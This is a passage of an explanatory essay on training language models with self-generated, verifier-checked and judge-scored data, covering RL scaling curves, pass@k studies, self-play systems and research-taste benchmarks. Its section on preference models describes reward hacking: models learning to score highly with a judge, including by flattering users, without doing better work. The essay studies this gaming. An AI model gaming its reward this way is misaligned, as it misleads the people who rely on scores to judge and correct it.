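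The inequality applies when the rewriter was trained on only the same 5 billion tokens as the model that uses its rewrites, but rewriting still worked in that case. The inequality doesn't apply to distillation, because a teacher trained on other texts adds information from them.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflict to an assumption that the reader has unlimited computing power. In the earlier example, the prime factors 83 and 97 add no information in Shannon's sense, because 8051 already determines them. But a reader who can't factor 8051 still learns something from seeing them. A rewrite can similarly help a model by stating plainly what the original text only implied.

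Finzi and colleagues divide what such a limited learner finds in data into randomness, which it can't predict with its computing power, and structure, which it can learn. They call the amount of structure epiplexity. To define it, they consider only models that run within the computing limit and choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and its remaining errors. Epiplexity is the amount of information in that model.

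A rough way to measure epiplexity is to plot the loss during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. Random characters have almost no epiplexity, because the loss stays flat. A page that repeats one sentence has little, because the loss drops at once and stays low. Text whose patterns take a long time to learn has much more.

Computation can increase epiplexity. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, produces shapes that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules, but a limited one does better by learning the shapes. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess and Go without any human games. It started with only the rules and a training method, both short to describe, and computation turned these into a large network full of knowledge about good play.

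Epiplexity measures how much a learner picks up, but Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee that what it learns will be useful for a particular task. It doesn't measure truth either, so a long, consistent textbook of invented medicine could have high epiplexity.

How much processing can add therefore depends on the subject. In mathematics, axioms determine which theorems follow from them, so a model could in principle reach new results by computation alone. In medicine, a model can work out what past trials imply, but it can't replace new trials. A short story needs no new measurements, so the inequality doesn't prevent a model from writing a better one than any in its training data.

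## Training on output that has been checked

A model might write a better story than any in its training data, but it learns nothing from this unless a person or program picks that story out from the rest. This selection adds information that rewriting cannot. Checking whether an attempt at a problem is right provides 0.72 bits of information on average if one attempt in five is right, but only about 0.01 bits if one in a thousand is.

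Developers use this information in a loop. The model makes many attempts, a verifier checks them, the developers train the model on the attempts that pass, and the improved model makes the next attempts. Unlike selection alone, this training improves the model's output even when nobody is selecting.

### From board games to mathematics

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way. Before each move, it searched ahead, guided by a network that estimated which moves were promising and who would win. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the search's moves and the game's result, which improved later searches. The rules of the game determine who won, so the check is never wrong. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent became harder to beat as it improved.

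In 2022 Eric Zelikman and others applied a similar loop, called STaR, to a language model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to right answers. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. After several rounds the model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on the answers alone.

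Reinforcement learning updates the model after every batch of attempts and also uses the failures. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a typical batch had 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each. A program checked the final answers and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The training signal for an attempt depends on its reward minus the average reward for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt gets +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

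DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning on checked output, without any human-written reasoning, had raised its R1-Zero model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this training took 100,000 hours of processor time, or 3.75% of the computing power used in pretraining.

### How accurate the check has to be

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 200 are right. A verifier that passes 90% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones keeps 180 right and 40 wrong, so 82% of the kept data are right. If it instead passes half of the wrong attempts, it keeps 400 of them, and only 31% of the kept data are right.

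In general, keeping only the attempts that pass a check multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by φ/ψ, where φ is the share of right attempts that pass and ψ is the share of wrong ones that pass. The better verifier multiplies the odds by 18 and the worse one by 1.8.

| Right before checking | Right after checking, if 5% of wrong attempts pass | Right after checking, if 50% of wrong attempts pass |
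|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 2% |
| 20% | 82% | 31% |
| 40% | 92% | 55% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore fail on hard ones. When only 1% of attempts are right, a verifier would have to pass just 0.2% of the wrong ones to keep the data 82% right. Proof checkers can reject wrong attempts that reliably, but most human judges can't.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when checked data are good enough to learn from. Their idealised model sorts examples into two classes and learns from unlimited synthetic labels, a share p of which are wrong. They prove that it ends up perfectly accurate if p is below

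p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if p is above it. This is the same as requiring that more than half of the kept labels are right. In the example above, 80% of the attempts are wrong. The better verifier has a p* of 0.95, so training succeeds. The worse one has a p* of 0.64, so it fails.

To test this on a harder task, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model's answer was within 1% of the correct one 20% of the time. The model could often produce a good answer but not identify it. At least one of its 50 most promising answers was within 1% in 60% of cases, but the answer to which it assigned the highest probability was that close in only 19%.

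They then trained new models on up to 10 million of its answers. The models trained on unchecked answers did worse than the original, even with 50 times as much data, but a perfect check almost doubled accuracy.

Imperfect checks also worked, and better than the theorem suggests. The new models began to beat the original at a p* of about 0.65, where the verifier passed roughly 54% of the wrong answers and only about 32% of the kept data were right. This is probably because eigenvalues don't fall into two classes. Wrong answers vary, so the right answer can be the most common one without being in the majority. A check that passes the same mistake every time would do much more harm.

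A stronger model doesn't always select better training data. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of news summaries and had it summarise all the articles. Training on the summaries to which Llama 2 itself assigned the highest probability produced a better model than the original, while training on those to which the stronger Llama 3 assigned the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama 2 was also given new articles, so the gain from its own selection doesn't show that a model can improve using only its own output. When the researchers instead kept the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones, the new model scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries, although the test also measured shared words.

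### How the gains grow with computing power

Khatri and colleagues' S-curve for reinforcement learning has a starting pass rate R₀, a ceiling M, a midpoint H and a steepness k. They also tried a power law, in which the distance to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^−k, where C is compute. When they fitted both curves to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours of processor time, the power law predicted a ceiling of 100% and the S-curve predicted 64.5%. When they left out the results before 5,000 hours, the power law predicted 74% and the S-curve still predicted 64.5%. The measured pass rate levelled off at about 65%.

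The two formulas differ mainly early on. Under a power law, each doubling of computing power adds less than the one before, from the start. Under an S-curve, the gains from each doubling first grow and then shrink. A power law fitted to the part where the gains are growing puts the ceiling far too high. Well past the midpoint, the S-curve is almost a power law, with a gap to the ceiling of about (M − R₀) × (H/C)^k.

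That gap closes quickly. In the longest run, k was 1.7, so late in training, ten times as much compute would cut the remaining gap by a factor of 50. In pretraining, a hundred times as much compute only halves the reducible loss. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems therefore gives large gains at first and then almost none.

Other teams have used a straight line, in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) defends this as an approximation, because the plateau appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. Both the line and the S-curve fitted its data very well. Extrapolating up to about twice the computing power was reliable for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning.

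A hypothetical curve shows why the line fails beyond that. The curve starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 65% and a midpoint at 10,000 hours, with k = 1.7. The line passes through the three points from 5,000 to 20,000 hours.

| Hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 31% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 20,000 | 54% | 54% |
| 40,000 | 61% | 66% |
| 80,000 | 64% | 78% |
| 160,000 | 65% | 90% |

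The ceiling is specific to one model, one training method and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on the same 53,000 or so problems. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, and so did larger batches. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes model size as the most powerful of these factors.

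Most details of the method affected how fast a model approached its ceiling more than they affected the ceiling itself. Switching to higher numerical precision had raised the ceiling under an earlier method, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the researchers had combined their best choices. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

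These curves help developers decide which training method to scale up, but we can't use them to predict when models will surpass people. They measure success on problems whose answers people already know, and adding harder problems or using a better base model starts a new curve.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning makes models succeed more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it also lets them solve problems that their base models could not. The paper compares the trained and base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

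The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. As training went on, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

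For example, suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had only made the models better at finding solutions their base models could already reach. But learning from a stronger model's reasoning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

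A base model with many attempts might also guess the final answer without valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked by hand each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. But on harder competition problems, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as right only if a judge model also accepted the reasoning, and the trained model then stayed ahead even with many attempts. Guessing still can't explain the whole effect, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

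Reinforcement learning stays close to the base model partly because it has few successes to learn from on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of producing at least one success. At a solve rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%, so the model hardly ever gets to learn from the problem. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that the usual method also tends to reinforce solutions that were already likely. An extra reward for rare correct proofs raised pass@k in theorem proving.

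Longer training on more varied problems can have a different result. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. The trained model did well on some puzzles that the base model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. On mathematics problems that the base model already solved fairly often, pass@128 sometimes fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

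Another approach is to order the problems so that the model always has some it can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Order plausibly matters because a model that gets better at medium problems may go from solving a hard one 0.1% of the time to 5%, which is often enough to learn from it.

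The distinction between gaining new abilities and becoming more reliable also breaks down on long tasks, where every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a 100-step proof about once in five billion attempts. If training raises that to 99%, it succeeds in 37% of attempts. The model hasn't learned any new kind of step, but it can now prove things it would almost never have proved before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a similar point. Even random text would contain a right answer after an astronomical number of attempts, so they limited k, the number of attempts, to realistic values of up to 1,024.

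Their evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that moderate amounts of reinforcement learning on short problems did little to extend what small and medium-sized open models could solve. It doesn't establish a limit on what models can learn from the much longer training that leading companies now use. The large gains in ability at equal loss don't settle the question either, because benchmarks mostly count single attempts.

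### Models that set their own problems

The loop needs new problems as well as a verifier, because a model that has solved all its problems has nothing left to learn from. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system from Andrew Zhao and others at the same Tsinghua laboratory as Yue's team, one model both sets and solves programming puzzles. In some puzzles, it writes a short program and an input, then tries to predict the output. In others, it tries to work out the input or the program. A computer runs the program to check the answer.

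The model earns a reward for solving puzzles and another for setting good ones. If it solves a share r of the attempts at a puzzle, the reward for setting it is

1 − r if r is above 0, and otherwise 0

so the best puzzles are hard but not impossible. One that the model solves in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875, and one that it always solves earns nothing.

Coding models trained without any human-written problems in this stage improved on programming and mathematics tests by an average of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Larger models gained more, but the comparison covers only three sizes, and all three models had been pretrained on plenty of human-written code and mathematics.

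R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and others (2025), trains a model without the computer check. One copy of the model writes mathematics questions, another copy answers each of them several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers match the most common one, because those questions are neither too easy nor too hard. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points in mathematics over three rounds.

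Over the same three rounds, however, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The majority vote served as the verifier, and it became less accurate as the questions got harder, so the solver trained on a larger share of wrong answers.

SPICE (2025) reports that systems of this kind improve at first and then stall or collapse, for two reasons. Errors in the questions and answers build up from round to round. The questioner also has no information that the solver lacks, so its questions become simpler and more repetitive. In SPICE, the questioner is given a document that the solver can't see, which provides new material and a more reliable answer. This raised scores by about 9 points in mathematics and 10 in general reasoning. People had written the documents, so the improvement no longer came from the model alone.

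Neither problem arises in chess, because the rules always determine the winner and a stronger opponent automatically creates harder positions. Running a program can check an answer just as reliably, but it doesn't show whether the puzzle was worth solving. A model can keep making its puzzles harder forever by adding pointless complications, and learning to solve those may do little to improve its work on real software.

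### Preference models and rubrics

People could in principle judge a model's stories during training, but it would take far too long. At five minutes per story, a batch of 768 attempts would take 64 hours to read. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400 batches, which would take over 470,000 hours.

Developers therefore train a preference model to imitate the judges. People compare pairs of answers, and the preference model learns to give each answer a score s, so that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

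1 / (1 + e^(−(s_a − s_b)))

Reinforcement learning then uses this score as the reward. The preference model can score millions of stories, but its only information about the judges' taste comes from the comparisons they made.

A rubric splits the judgement into separate questions. For a story, these might be whether the ending follows from the main character's choices, whether the dialogue sounds different for each speaker, and whether the text avoids stock phrases. Another model answers each question, and the reward is a weighted total. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used a rubric to train its Kimi K2 model (2025) on creative writing and other tasks without a clear right answer. The model compared its own answers using the rubric, while training on tasks with checkable answers kept improving its judgement. Some of the rubric's rules, including one against opening with praise for the user,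 were meant to stop the model from raising its score without improving its answers.

A model games a score when it learns to earn a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a judge passes half of all good stories, but always passes stories with a certain kind of tearful ending, however bad. At first, 20% of the model's stories are good and 0.1% are bad ones with the tearful ending. If each round trains the model to reproduce whatever passed, the ratio of these bad stories to good ones doubles every round, and after eight rounds the bad stories outnumber the good ones.

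Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large preference model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned from its choices and then provided the reward. As training continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score followed

d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, a measure of how far training has moved it. The constants α and β depend on the judge. True quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5, and by a d of 12 the whole gain is gone. Larger judges allowed bigger gains before the decline. So there is a scaling law for work without an automatic check, but part of what it predicts is the point at which more training makes the work worse.

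The problem persists in newer models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, though it is consistent with heavy training on automatic scores.

A judge can also be useless without being gamed. The model judge that gave every machine-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity would give all 16 attempts at a story the same reward, so the training signal for each would be zero and the writing model would learn nothing.

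### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are another kind of creative work that can't be checked automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher was confident about both proposals and rated one at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

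The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time, based on scores from people who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where one of those people had scored both proposals, they agreed 83% of the time.

Even the 60% score may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 points, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about four times in ten. But Fable 5's score also rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, which makes pure luck less likely.

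Doing well on other tasks didn't seem to help models much on TASTE. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general agent benchmarks, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE.

Opus wrote each proposal in response to a question, and some of the models' mistakes came from judging how well the proposal answered it. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on this, but the models often did. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

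The human figure of 77% applies to pairs with an unusually clear winner. Before the discussions and without any filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and no web search. Both might have done better with more effort.

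For the training loop, a judge with 60% accuracy is very weak. If a developer trained on the winner of each pair, 60% of the examples would be the better proposal, compared with 50% if the winners were chosen at random. In the verifier arithmetic, this judge multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the researchers multiply them by 3.3, while the good verifier described earlier multiplied them by 18.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids human judges by comparing models' proposals with what researchers later published. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They matched the broad directions researchers took in 2026 but did far worse on the concrete approaches. This measures how well a model predicts what researchers will publish, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

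Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems, measuring how much computing power each needed to reach a given result. The models and experts designed their own experiments, and the same coding program ran the experiments for all the models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The size of the lead is uncertain because there were only eight problems.

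The tasks differ in more than whether there is a measurement. TasteVal gives the model a problem, while TASTE tests judgement about which problem and approach are worth pursuing. But in TasteVal the model also uses the result of each experiment to correct its judgement before designing the next one, and developers can use the final score as a reward in training. A novelist gets similar feedback only from readers, who respond slowly and agree much less about the result.
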